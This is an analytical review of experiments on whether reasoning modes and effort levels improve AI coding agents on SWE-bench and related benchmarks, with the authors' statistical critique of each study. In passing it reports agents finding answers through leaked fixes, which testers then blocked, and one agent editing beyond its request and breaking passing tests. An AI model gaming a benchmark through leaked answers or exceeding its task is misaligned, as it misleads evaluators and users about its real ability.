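R1's training history gives a clearer hint. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic problems. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while the chat model V3 scored 39.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, R1-Zero scored 43.2% and V3 scored 42.0%. Reasoning training had doubled the chat model's result on contest mathematics but added only about one point on repository tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

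Guo and colleagues say R1 was not hugely better than V3 at software engineering because they did little reinforcement learning on software tasks. Evaluating each attempt at such a task takes a long time, which slows the training. The later stages of R1's training, which included data on code engineering, raised its score from 43.2% to 49.2%, with a dip to 39.6% on the way. Most individual stages changed the score by less than the usual noise.

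V3.1's results showed how much agent training could add without a reasoning phase. With thinking off, it solved 66.0% of SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's harness, about 21 points more than either the chat model V3-0324 or the reasoning model R1-0528. It scored 31.3% on the early Terminal-Bench, more than twice V3-0324's score and over five times R1-0528's. DeepSeek attributes the gains to training aimed at tool use and agent tasks. None of the gain came from a reasoning phase during the task, but some may have come from extra pretraining, because DeepSeek had also continued V3's pretraining on about 840 billion tokens with longer contexts.

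DeepSeek published no score for V3.1 as a coding agent with thinking on. The model supported general tool calls only with thinking off, though it had a special format for search tools in thinking mode. DeepSeek advertised the model as its "first step toward the agent era" and evidently believed that an agent did not need the reasoning phase, even though thinking made the model much better at contest problems.

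Differences of this size also appear between models of the same kind. Among reasoning models, CAISI measured 44.6% for R1-0528, 19 points above the original R1. Among chat models, Vals AI tested two from Mistral in mini-SWE-agent and measured 62.8% for Devstral 2, which was built for coding agents, and 41.4% for the general-purpose Mistral Large 3. That 21-point gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. Devstral 2 also beat the reasoning models Grok 4 (57.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (54.4%) in the same harness.

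### A small model trained on software tasks

If training on the right tasks matters this much, a small reasoning model trained on software tasks should be able to catch up with large reasoning models that lack that training. Ma and colleagues built such a model, SWE-Reasoner, which has 32 billion parameters compared with R1's 671 billion. They report that it solved 46.0% of SWE-bench Verified, against 45.6% for o1 and 41.2% for R1.

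Ma and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open chat model for programming, and collected 9,000 issues from 300 GitHub repositories, leaving out the repositories used in SWE-bench. R1 worked through each issue in stages, finding the relevant files, locating the fault, writing a patch and checking it with a script that reproduced the bug. The researchers compared R1's work with the developers' own fixes and kept the correct stages. They dropped issues that the original Qwen model could solve at the first attempt, and trained it to imitate R1's reasoning and actions on the rest.

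SWE-Reasoner's 46.0% came from a search with a budget of eight, so it is not a like-for-like result. The harness generates several candidates at each stage, and a separately trained model scores them. The harness then runs tests on the candidate patches, and another trained model breaks any ties. In a single ordinary run, SWE-Reasoner solved 37.6%, less than R1 and slightly less than the chat model V3. Even with the search, it solved only two more tasks out of 500 than o1 and one fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

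So the main result doesn't show that software training lets a small model overtake o1. A control experiment in the same paper is more useful. Ma and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write short reasoning for each action on the same issues, in place of R1's long reasoning. They then filtered the results in the same way and trained another copy of the same Qwen model on them.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Solve rate | Right file found | Hardest tasks solved |
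|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.0% | 60.7% | 3% |
| Trained on short reasoning | 28.8% | 69.2% | 4% |
| Trained on long reasoning (SWE-Reasoner) | 37.6% | 72.2% | 24% |

These results suggest that training on the right tasks does not explain the whole gap. After software training with short reasoning, the model found the right file much more often but solved hardly any more issues. Training on the same issues with long reasoning raised its score by nearly 10 points. The benefit was concentrated in hard tasks, which few of the top 30 leaderboard agents had solved. Both trained models solved 91% of the easiest tasks.

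QwQ, a general reasoning model of the same size, complicates the result further. It scored 36.8% in the same harness, within a point of SWE-Reasoner, without any of this software training. Its developers may have trained it on agent tasks, so it isn't a clean control. But its score suggests that for models of this size, general reasoning training carried over to repository tasks better than it did for R1-Zero.

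Neither result shows whether the reasoning helped during training or during the task. Ma and colleagues tested each version in the style it had learned, so the comparison is roughly between *d* and *a*. They didn't run SWE-Reasoner with its reasoning phase switched off, which would have given *c*. The two sets of training examples also came from different teachers, and R1's may have been better in ways unrelated to length.

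### Whether the training itself depends on reasoning

A large training effect could itself result from reasoning. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model tries, and a model that writes a long analysis before an edit tries more approaches. The developer can later train a model to make the same decisions without writing out the analysis. The skill then appears with thinking off and counts as a training effect in the two-by-two table, even though the model might never have found it without long reasoning.

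Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in R1-Zero's reasoning during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. Guo and colleagues argue that imitating human solutions would have taught reflection and checking less well, because people tend to leave them out of what they write down.

Developers pass reasoning skills on to chat models. According to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, and internal versions of R1 generated the ones for reasoning tasks. V3 is therefore not purely a chat model, and the gap between its score and R1's may understate the total value of reasoning, as may the gap between DeepSeek-V4's modes.

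The argument is weaker for agents than for mathematics. A model solving a maths problem can try things out only in its own text, while a coding agent can try things out by acting. If a chat model happens to run a test before submitting and the test exposes a mistake, reinforcement learning can reward that habit without any long reasoning. R1-Zero's new habits of checking and backtracking helped it a lot on AIME but very little on SWE-bench Verified.

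A direct test would train two copies of one base model by reinforcement learning on the same repository tasks with the same amount of computation. One copy would reason at length during training and the other would not. The experimenters would then score both with thinking off. If the copy that had reasoned scored higher, that would indicate that long reasoning during training improves skills the model can later use without it. The control experiment with SWE-Reasoner resembles this test, but it used imitation instead of reinforcement learning and left the reasoning on.

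The answer would affect how a developer trains the next model. It matters much less to a user deciding whether to pay for reasoning tokens, because the model can use what it learned in training with reasoning on or off.

### Fewer pure chat models to compare

DeepSeek stopped offering separate chat and reasoning models in August 2025. Its API names deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, which had referred to V3 and R1, now referred to the two modes of V3.1. OpenAI still offered a chat version of GPT-5 that month, gpt-5-chat-latest, and stressed that it was a different model from GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort. The chat version would have been the natural comparison for GPT-5, but OpenAI's table of coding results doesn't include it.

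By 2026, testers had begun to report how much reasoning each model was set to use. CAISI lists scores on SWE-bench Verified of 81% for GPT-5.5 at the xhigh reasoning setting, 79% for Claude Opus 4.6 at max and 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro at max. All three settings are at or near the top of the model's range, so the list compares the models at their best and includes no chat models.

Vals AI instead runs each model with its provider's default settings. None of the 29 highest-scoring entries in its final SWE-bench Verified table has a label for thinking or effort, so the table doesn't show how much any of them reasoned. CAISI also doesn't name the mode it used for an older model, DeepSeek's V3.1. Its score of 54.8% is 11 points below DeepSeek's own figure with thinking off, and the difference could come from the mode, the harness or both.

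Cell *a* of the two-by-two table is therefore mostly empty for the leading models of late 2026. A model run at an effort level of "none" belongs in cell *c*, not cell *a*, because it has had the same reasoning training as at its higher levels. Kimi K3 has no such level, so its cell *c* is empty too.

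## Experiments that switch thinking on and off in the same model

Testers can fill cell *c* by running a reasoning model with its thinking switched off. If they keep the harness, tasks and limits the same, the gap *d* − *c* must come from the switch or from chance.

If the developer trained the model mostly with thinking on, part of the drop in score when thinking is switched off may come from the model having less training in that mode, rather than from the loss of reasoning itself.

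### What the switch does to the model

In thinking mode, a Qwen3 model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before answering. To turn thinking off, the software begins the model's reply with an empty pair of markers. Because the reasoning section is already closed, the model goes straight to its answer.

Some models are trained to work with thinking off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that the Qwen team trained its two flagship Qwen3 models on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples, then passed both modes on to the smaller models. DeepSeek-V4's training also included specialists for its Non-think mode. These models may still have had less training on long agent runs with thinking off.

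*SWE-AGILE* (2026) reports an agent that performed much worse with thinking disabled. With thinking on at each step and old reasoning discarded, it solved 15.83% of SWE-bench Verified in an average of 15.77 steps. With thinking disabled, it averaged 43.95 steps and had a success rate of 0.03. That figure is probably a fraction, meaning 3%, since solving just one of the 500 tasks would give 0.2%. The agent may have depended on the reasoning, or it may never have learned to work without it, and the scores fit both explanations.

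A model with thinking off can still reason in its visible text, so comparing the number of tokens it writes in each mode is a useful check on an on/off result.

### DeepSeek's scores for both modes

DeepSeek published scores for its two V4 models, Flash and the larger Pro, in each mode. It ran all the coding-agent tests in its own harness, which has a shell, a file editor and a limit of 500 steps. The table compares Non-think with Think High and leaves out Think Max, which also adds an instruction to the prompt.

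| Benchmark | Flash, off → on | Gain | Pro, off → on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% → 78.6% | 4.9 | 73.6% → 79.4% | 5.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 49.1% → 52.3% | 3.2 | 52.1% → 54.4% | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.7% → 70.2% | 0.5 | 69.8% → 74.1% | 4.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 49.1% → 56.6% | 7.5 | 59.1% → 63.3% | 4.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (single-call) | 55.2% → 88.4% | 33.2 | 56.8% → 89.8% | 33.0 |

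Thinking raised the solve rate in all eight agent comparisons, by about 4 points on average. Several of the gains could individually be chance, but if thinking made no difference, all eight solve rates would change in the same direction less than 1% of the time. The two gains on SWE-bench Verified are also larger than the difference that can occur between two single runs of the same agent, which is roughly 4 points.

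On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems, the gain was about eight times as large. A difference in this direction fits the earlier calculation for short tasks, since an agent can catch some of its errors by running tests. But contest problems also need more intricate algorithms than most repository repairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running tests. For its reasoning benchmarks, *DeepSeek-V4* also lists a context window of 8,000 tokens for Non-think and 128,000 for Think High, so some of the 33-point gain may come from the difference in window size.

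Thinking raised scores more than model size did on SWE-bench Verified, but less on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Flash has 284 billion parameters and Pro has 1.6 trillion, yet they scored the same on SWE-bench Verified with thinking off. Flash with thinking on beat Pro with thinking off by 5 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Pro with thinking off beat Flash with thinking on by 2.5 points.

These gains are small compared with the progress between generations of DeepSeek's models. V4-Flash scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Verified with thinking off, 29 points higher than the 44.6% that R1-0528, an older reasoning model, scored in 2025. The harnesses and base models also changed, and V4's training drew on specialist models that reasoned at length.

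The same report contains a smaller comparison using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek collected coding tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 as a test set. Opus 4.5 passed 70% of them without thinking and 73% with it, a difference of one task.

### One model in three harnesses

Liu and Han tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where reasoning might matter most. They ran it in mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source coding agent OpenCode. In each one, the model attempted every task twice with thinking on and twice with it off, without web access.

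The server blocked thinking, which made the switch work identically in all three harnesses. It closed the thinking block before the model wrote anything and banned the opening marker, so the model could not start another block later.

| Harness | Passed, on | Passed, off | Change (points) | Tasks better / worse | Median steps | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 28 of 90 | 18 of 90 | −11.1 | 2 / 10 | 106.5 → 98 | 25,198 → 20,582 |
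| Claude Code | 21 of 90 | 22 of 87 | +2.2 | 7 / 5 | 103.5 → 126 | 27,761 → 24,550 |
| OpenCode | 15 of 88 | 16 of 86 | +3.4 | 7 / 5 | 56 → 78.5 | 14,018 → 15,950 |

Some denominators are below 90 because faults in the testing program spoiled nine attempts. The changes are calculated from each task's average result with thinking on and off, so they differ slightly from changes calculated from the raw counts.

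Turning thinking off significantly lowered the agent's scores only in mini-SWE-agent (p = 0.04). Scores rose slightly in the other two harnesses, but those increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77 in each). Liu and Han conclude that the value of thinking depends on the harness.

The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but weak. Testing three harnesses gives three chances of a false positive, and the usual correction, which multiplies the p-value by three, raises it from 0.04 to about 0.12. The thinking-on runs in mini-SWE-agent may also have scored high by chance. With thinking on, the model solved 31% of the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 23% in Claude Code, but it did about equally well in both harnesses on the benchmark's easier tasks. With thinking off, it solved between 19% and 25% of the hard tasks, depending on the harness.

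Turning thinking off lowered scores by an average of 1.8 points across the three harnesses. There were only 45 tasks, so this result is compatible both with no effect and with the 4-point difference in DeepSeek's tests.

The step counts fit the idea that an agent can make up for missing reasoning by taking extra steps. With thinking off, the median number of steps rose by 22% in Claude Code and by 40% in OpenCode, the two harnesses where the score held up. The median fell by 8% in mini-SWE-agent, where the score dropped.

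With thinking off, the model's median output fell by only 12% in Claude Code and 18% in mini-SWE-agent, and rose by 14% in OpenCode. This output includes commands and code, so it does not prove that the model moved its reasoning into the visible text. But because turning thinking off did not make the agent write far less, a small change in its score is weak evidence that reasoning is useless.

The switch had a stronger effect on HY4-Preview's output length. Liu and Han ran this model through its vendor's API, in Claude Code only, initially once in each mode. Turning thinking off cut its mean output from 43,900 tokens to 17,500 and the number of tasks it passed from 23 to 18 out of 45. It failed nine tasks that it had solved with thinking on and solved four that it had failed, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.27). A rerun with thinking on passed 24 tasks, so the first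 score in that mode was probably not a fluke. The score with thinking off might be, because it comes from a single run.

HY4-Preview also lost 11.1 points with thinking off, but in Claude Code, where Qwen had lost nothing. Its median number of steps also rose, from 75 to 90, but the extra steps did not prevent the loss. The difference in score was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), but with so few tasks, that is weak evidence that thinking made no difference. Turning thinking off cut the cost by 25%, much less than the 60% fall in output, because most of an agent's tokens are input that it rereads at every step.

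### A year-old Claude Code with no reasoning tokens

Liu and Han also came across an on/off comparison when they ran Claude Opus 5 in a September 2025 release of Claude Code to see how much difference a year of work on the harness had made. That release does not by default turn on extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the reasoning phase, and the model produced no reasoning tokens.

The old release still passed 34 of the 45 hardest tasks, while three control runs with the newer release passed 36, 35 and 35. The old release cost an average of $0.73 per task, 44% as much as the controls.

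Even without reasoning tokens, Opus 5 did far better than the weaker models did with thinking on. The best of those models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, passed 27 of the same tasks in its best harness. On these tasks, the choice of model mattered much more than whether thinking was on.

The matching scores don't isolate the effect of thinking, because the old release differed in more than its thinking setting. Liu and Han note that most changes between harness releases concern prompts, tools and the handling of the conversation history. A gain from one of these changes could cancel out a loss from another.

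The token counts give some reason to suspect other differences. In a typical control run, the agent wrote about 15,000 output tokens, of which 5,000 to 6,000 were reasoning. With the old release, it wrote about 3,400. Removing only the reasoning tokens would have left 9,000 to 10,000, so the agent must also have written much less outside its reasoning phase with the old release. Thinking may encourage longer messages and more checking, or the new release may include instructions to produce them.

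Another of Liu and Han's runs suggests that reasoning and running code can partly replace each other. They removed the shell from the newer Claude Code, so Opus 5 could read and edit files but not run commands. The model wrote a median of 10,031 reasoning tokens, about twice as many as in the control runs, and passed 34 tasks. This is consistent with the model reasoning through what it could no longer test. However, this was only one run, and Opus 5 may know some of these public repositories and their fixes well enough to need neither reasoning nor testing.

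### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The well-known claim that more reasoning makes agents worse comes from an earlier and much broader test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks at a total cost of about $40,000. It compared no reasoning with high reasoning in three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1), and low with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's o4-mini, which always reasons.

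With higher reasoning effort, accuracy fell in 17 of 36 comparisons, rose in 15 and was unchanged in four. The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the results support only the weaker claim that accuracy did not improve in a majority of comparisons (21 of 36, including the ties).

Only nine of the 36 comparisons used the two benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues class as software engineering. These are SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and USACO, a set of problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. The other 27 covered web browsing, customer service and scientific work, some of which also involves code.

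| Comparison | Benchmarks | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, none → high | Software engineering | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude models, none → high | Other | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| o4-mini, low → high | Software engineering | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| o4-mini, low → high | Other | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The evidence that reasoning hurts therefore comes mainly from Claude models on tasks other than software engineering. The largest drop was in airline customer service, where Opus 4.1 fell from 54% to 32%. On software engineering, the Claude results are about even.

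These comparisons are also too noisy to show much. In the four none-to-high comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, the scores changed by +4, 0, +4 and −2 points, which is at most two tasks out of 50. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run of most combinations. The leaderboard's page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, later listed an average of 61% for two runs of Opus 4.1 without reasoning, plus or minus 7 points, so the two runs scored 54% and 68%. This seven-task difference is larger than any effect of reasoning in the original comparisons.

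Newer models on the same page did better with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 68% to 72% in one pair of runs and from 34% to 40% in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 24% in both runs without reasoning and 44% with high reasoning. Haiku's ten-task gain would be hard to attribute to chance if both settings used the same harness.

For models from companies other than OpenAI, "high" was also a modest setting, with a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens. OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its own levels correspond to, so the o4-mini comparison may involve far more reasoning than the Claude ones.

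A budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens probably limits an agent less than it seems to, because it applies to each call separately. In Liu and Han's control runs, Opus 5 wrote about 150 reasoning tokens per step, so that limit would seldom have stopped it. An older model may have behaved differently, but agents generally spread their reasoning over many calls.

The thinking limit is more likely to matter on a contest problem, where the model may need to work out a whole algorithm at once. On USACO, o4-mini rose from 30.9% at low effort to 58.0% at high. With thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, Opus 4.1 gained only 3.3 points and Sonnet 3.7 lost 2.6. The Claude results are therefore weak evidence of what a larger budget would have done on such problems.

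On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the Claude agents cost less with high reasoning than with none in all four comparisons, by between 3% and 38%, probably because they took fewer steps and so reread less history. The leaderboard's cost figures use the full price for reread text, so the saving might have been smaller or disappeared with the usual discount for cached input.

### Reasoning at fixed points in the work

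A thinking switch leaves the model to decide what to reason about. Another way to test reasoning is to have the harness require it at particular stages. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a harness called DeskCheck, which makes the model work through what the code would do when finding the fault, repairing it, auditing the repair and validating the result.

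The researchers switched off only these explicit reasoning steps and kept the same model (MiniMax-M3) and the harness's other operations. The agent then solved 53% of a sample of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the same share as with mini-SWE-agent. Restoring the reasoning stage by stage raised the share to 56%, 58%, 61% and finally 68%.

The total gain of 15 points is more than six times what Think High added to DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, but the model and harness were different. Requiring more reasoning also uses more computation, and other sensible uses of that computation might have produced part of the gain.

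The largest single increase, 7 points, came from the validation stage, where the model had to reason about inputs and expected outputs before writing tests. Better tests catch more of the agent's mistakes, which raises *r* in the earlier calculation. If that is why the score rose, reasoning helped most by improving the feedback the agent got from running code. An agent with thinking switched on can reason about something else instead, so a small gain from the switch may partly reflect what the model reasoned about.

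## Experiments that raise the effort level step by step

Testing a model with thinking on and off gives only two scores. If they are close, the model might still do much better with far more reasoning, or more reasoning might not help. Testers can find out by running the same tasks at each effort level. Sun and colleagues did this with eight models, but left out the max level for the four proprietary ones because of its price.

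The experiments used two single-call benchmarks and two agent benchmarks. AIME 2026 has 30 competition maths problems, and each model attempted every problem ten times per level. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with four attempts at each. The agent benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the sample of 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, with one run per task at each level.

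The SWE-Bench Pro tasks came in two versions, the original and a corrected one in which agents could not look up the published fixes in the repository's history or on the web. The scores here are from the corrected version unless the text names the original.

### Large gains in mathematics and small ones in repositories

GPT-5.6 Terra solved 7.3% of the AIME problems with reasoning set to none and 97.0% with it set to xhigh. On the repository tasks, the same change raised its score from 52.3% to 61.4%, which is four more tasks out of 44. The table gives the results for the seven models that have a "none" setting, with 95% intervals in brackets. The highest level is xhigh for the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, and max for the others.

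| Model | AIME 2026, none → highest | Gain | SWE-Bench Pro, none → highest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% [2–14] → 97.0% [94–99] | 89.7 | 52.3% [38–66] → 61.4% [47–74] | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3% [14–38] → 96.7% [93–99] | 71.4 | 40.9% [28–56] → 56.8% [42–70] | 15.9 |
| Inkling | 25.7% [18–34] → 94.3% [86–100] | 68.6 | 43.2% [30–58] → 54.5% [40–68] | 11.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.0% [35–57] → 90.7% [81–98] | 44.7 | 50.0% [36–64] → 43.2% [30–58] | −6.8 |
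| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% [42–68] → 99.7% [99–100] | 44.4 | 43.2% [30–58] → 59.1% [44–72] | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0% [52–77] → 95.3% [92–98] | 30.3 | 56.8% [42–70] → 72.7% [58–84] | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% [68–90] → 97.3% [92–100] | 17.6 | 50.0% [36–64] → 50.0% [36–64] | 0.0 |
| Mean | | 52.4 | | 8.8 |

Kimi K3 always reasons. Raising its effort level from low to max increased its score from 65.7% to 90.7% on AIME and from 54.5% to 70.5% on the repository tasks.

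Every AIME gain in the table is far too large to be chance. On the repository tasks, the two intervals overlap for every model, and the margin of error for a single model is roughly 11 to 15 points, so few of those gains mean much individually. The mean gain of 9 points is more reliable. If the seven models' errors are independent, its margin of error shrinks by a factor of √7, to about 4 to 6 points, so the gain is probably real. But all seven models worked on the same 44 tasks, and the result might differ on another 44.

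A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the contrast. With reasoning off, the seven models averaged 43% on AIME and 48% on the repository tasks. At the highest effort level, they gained 93% of the points they had been missing on AIME but only 17% on the repository tasks. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken, so the models had less room to improve there than their scores suggest. If all of those tasks were unsolvable, the models would have gained about 40% of the points still available, which is less than half the share they gained on AIME.

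AIME is also an extreme case among single-call benchmarks. On GPQA, six of these models gained 18 points on average, about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score. Many science questions depend on a fact that a model either has or lacks, whereas a competition problem needs a long chain of steps. On Terminal-Bench, the three GPT-5.6 models, Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 12 points on average, with Luna gaining 31 and Inkling losing 6.

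Some models did worse at a low reasoning level than with no reasoning. Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on AIME with no reasoning and 72.3% at the low level, though the intervals overlap. It may have scored high without reasoning because it wrote out its working in the visible answer. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) found that a related model, Claude Opus 5, wrote more visible text with thinking disabled.

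Raising Inkling's effort setting from none to low tripled its AIME score to 77.7% but cut its repository score from 43.2% to 25.0% [15–39] and its Terminal-Bench score from 42.7% to 31.5%. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, it lost 20 of 44 tasks, more than chance can explain. The two settings probably differ in more than the amount of reasoning. "None" removes the reasoning phase, and an agent can respond by taking more steps, as Luna did, while "low" may act as an instruction to cut back on everything, including the steps the model needs.

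This may also be why the gains came at different effort levels. On AIME, the lowest reasoning level brought 41 of the 52 points. On the repository tasks, it brought fewer than 2 of the 9 points, or 5 of 8 if Inkling is left out. Comparing only "none" and "low" would therefore capture most of reasoning's benefit in mathematics but could miss much of it in a coding agent.

### Tasks solved at low effort and lost at high

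On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest, which would not happen if more effort only added ability. When Sol went from high to xhigh, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

Sun and colleagues call these losses regressions but accept that chance can produce them. Sol's 13 changed results split eight to five, and 13 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than half the time.

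They checked this on DeepSWE, whose publishers had released four runs per task at each effort level for 113 tasks. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed, and a solved task as lost only if all four runs at the next level failed. Every model still lost at least one task each time the effort level was raised. Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh, while GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost 8 between high and max.

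Even with four runs at each effort level, a task can appear lost at the higher level by chance. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving a task in each run at both levels. It will pass at least once in four runs 68% of the time and fail all four 32% of the time. The task will therefore appear solved at the lower level and lost at the higher one in 22% of comparisons, even though the model's chance of solving it is the same at both. The losses on DeepSWE were about as common as chance would produce, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that higher effort systematically lowers the chance of solving a task.

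Even a rerun at the same effort level loses some tasks and gains others, so the net change is the useful number for judging an effort level. The paper's abstract nevertheless emphasizes the losses, and a reader could easily take them as evidence of harm.

### Feature tickets and harder repairs

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) tested newer models on 20 tickets asking for new features in Fizzy, an application built with the web framework Ruby on Rails. Each model attempted every ticket three times at its default effort level and three times at its top level, for 60 runs per model at each level.

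| Model | Levels | Success | Cost of 60 runs | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium → max | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 | 9 → 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium → max | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 | 3 → 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium → max | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 | 11 → 30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium → max | 10% → 20% | $158 → $782 | 12 → 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high → max | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 | 24 → 33 |
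| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | high → max | 12% → 17% | $23 → $33 | 27 → 39 |
| Grok 4.6 | high → xhigh | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 | 17 → 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high → max | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 | 23 → 45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium → high | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 | 27 → 25 |

(DeepSeek's figures come from a second set of runs, after the testers had closed a route by which the agent was finding answers.)

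With 60 runs per setting, a change in score is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least about 17 points in the middle of the range, or somewhat less near zero. Astra's gain of 18 points and Luna's of 27 are large enough. The gains of 10 points or less are not, and neither is Gemini's loss, which amounts to three runs.

The top setting also increased reasoning by very different amounts across providers. It multiplied reasoning tokens per step by about three to eight in OpenAI's models, but raised them by about 60% for Claude Opus 5, 25% for Grok and only 3% for Gemini. Kryukov and colleagues conclude that more reasoning doesn't automatically give better results. Fable 5.1 fits that conclusion, since it took twice as long and failed the same tickets on the same checks. But among the providers with published increases, the largest gains came with the largest increases in reasoning. Gemini's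 result provides almost no evidence about the value of reasoning, because the model hardly reasoned more.

The increase to max was also larger for OpenAI's models, because their default is medium and Anthropic's is high. At its default, Luna took 19 steps per run and solved nothing. At max, it took 90 steps per run, ran the test suite five times as often and succeeded in 16 of the 60 runs. Longer reasoning may have contributed, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the extra steps and testing.

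Weinberger and Hozez tested whether more effort helps on hard repairs. They chose 25 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose human fixes changed at least two files and 40 lines, and ran two Claude models in Claude Code at three effort levels. Before the main runs, they used a test prompt to confirm that the effort setting worked. Between low and xhigh, output rose from about 5,300 to 35,100 tokens for Sonnet 5 and from 9,000 to 21,700 for Opus 5. The table shows how many tasks each model solved, with the cost per solved task in brackets.

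| Model | Low | High | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 ($0.75) | 18 ($1.89) | 16 ($3.62) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 ($1.76) | 19 ($2.32) | 17 ($3.00) |

Opus 5 showed no measurable gain from higher effort. At high effort, Sonnet 5 solved seven tasks that it failed at low effort and lost none (p = 0.016), but this was a secondary comparison. The registered primary comparison, between low and xhigh, had six gains and one loss (p = 0.125), and only three of the six gains held up in a second run. In all three, the low-effort agent had made an incomplete change across several modules. Existing tests tend to miss such mistakes, so additional reasoning can help more.

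All six runs that timed out and all four that ended with an empty patch were at high or xhigh effort. One of Opus 5's losses at xhigh was a run that timed out with nothing written. In another, the agent edited more than the request called for and broke tests that had been passing. Timeouts would be rarer with a longer time limit.

Sonnet 5 improved with more effort here, but its SWE-Bench Pro scores stayed flat, between 48% and 57% at every effort level. The two experiments used different tasks, harnesses and limits, and neither sample is large. Sonnet 5 seems to benefit sometimes from more effort on multi-file repairs, but the size of the benefit can't be determined from these experiments.

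Cognition's FrontierCode also rewards complete changes, and its results allow a rough estimate of how much extra effort improved one model's score. Cognition reports that on version 1.1, SWE-2 scored 50.0% at its best effort level, and that at medium effort it scored higher than its predecessor SWE-1.7, which scored 42.0%. Going from medium to the best level therefore added less than 8 points, although runs at max took nearly twice as many steps on average as runs at medium.

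### Budgets that may not bind and tasks that are too easy

Extra reasoning may still be helping when the score curve looks flat. In *Confucius Code Agent*, Wong, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude 4 Sonnet with three thinking budgets on part of SWE-bench Verified. The solve rate was 67.3% with 8,000 tokens, 68.4% with 16,000 and 68.7% with 32,000. They describe this as diminishing returns beyond 16,000 tokens, meaning that each further token adds less improvement than the one before.

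The total rise of 1.4 points is smaller than the usual difference between two identical runs. A simpler explanation than diminishing returns is that the agent may seldom have reached even the lowest budget, because the budgets applied to each call separately, like the 4,096-token limit on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In that case, raising the budget barely changed how much the agent reasoned. Wong and colleagues couldn't check this because Anthropic's interface returned only a summary of the reasoning.

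Curves also flatten when scores approach the maximum, which is called a ceiling effect. Sol solved 96.7% of AIME at low effort and gained 3.0 points at xhigh, out of a possible 3.3. On such a test, the gain would be small however much the extra reasoning helped.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, tested Opus 5 at five effort levels on two large programming jobs: the core of a business-management system and a drawing engine for computer-aided design. The agent passed every check on both jobs at all five levels, but the cost rose from $1.00 to $4.79 on the business system and from $6.95 to $15.93 on the drawing engine.

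Liu and colleagues had picked the drawing engine because it passed 29 of 31 checks, which seemed to leave room for improvement. The same two checks then failed at every effort level, which made the researchers suspicious, and they found that faults in the grading program had caused both failures. After the repair, all five runs scored 31 out of 31. The researchers explicitly decline to conclude that effort doesn't matter.

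The same problem limits a much larger set of runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified at low, high and max effort, done mainly to study how the wording of a task affects its cost. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, averaged over all levels, so max effort could barely improve the success rate on those four. It cost between 3.6 and 6.5 times as much as low effort, depending on the task.

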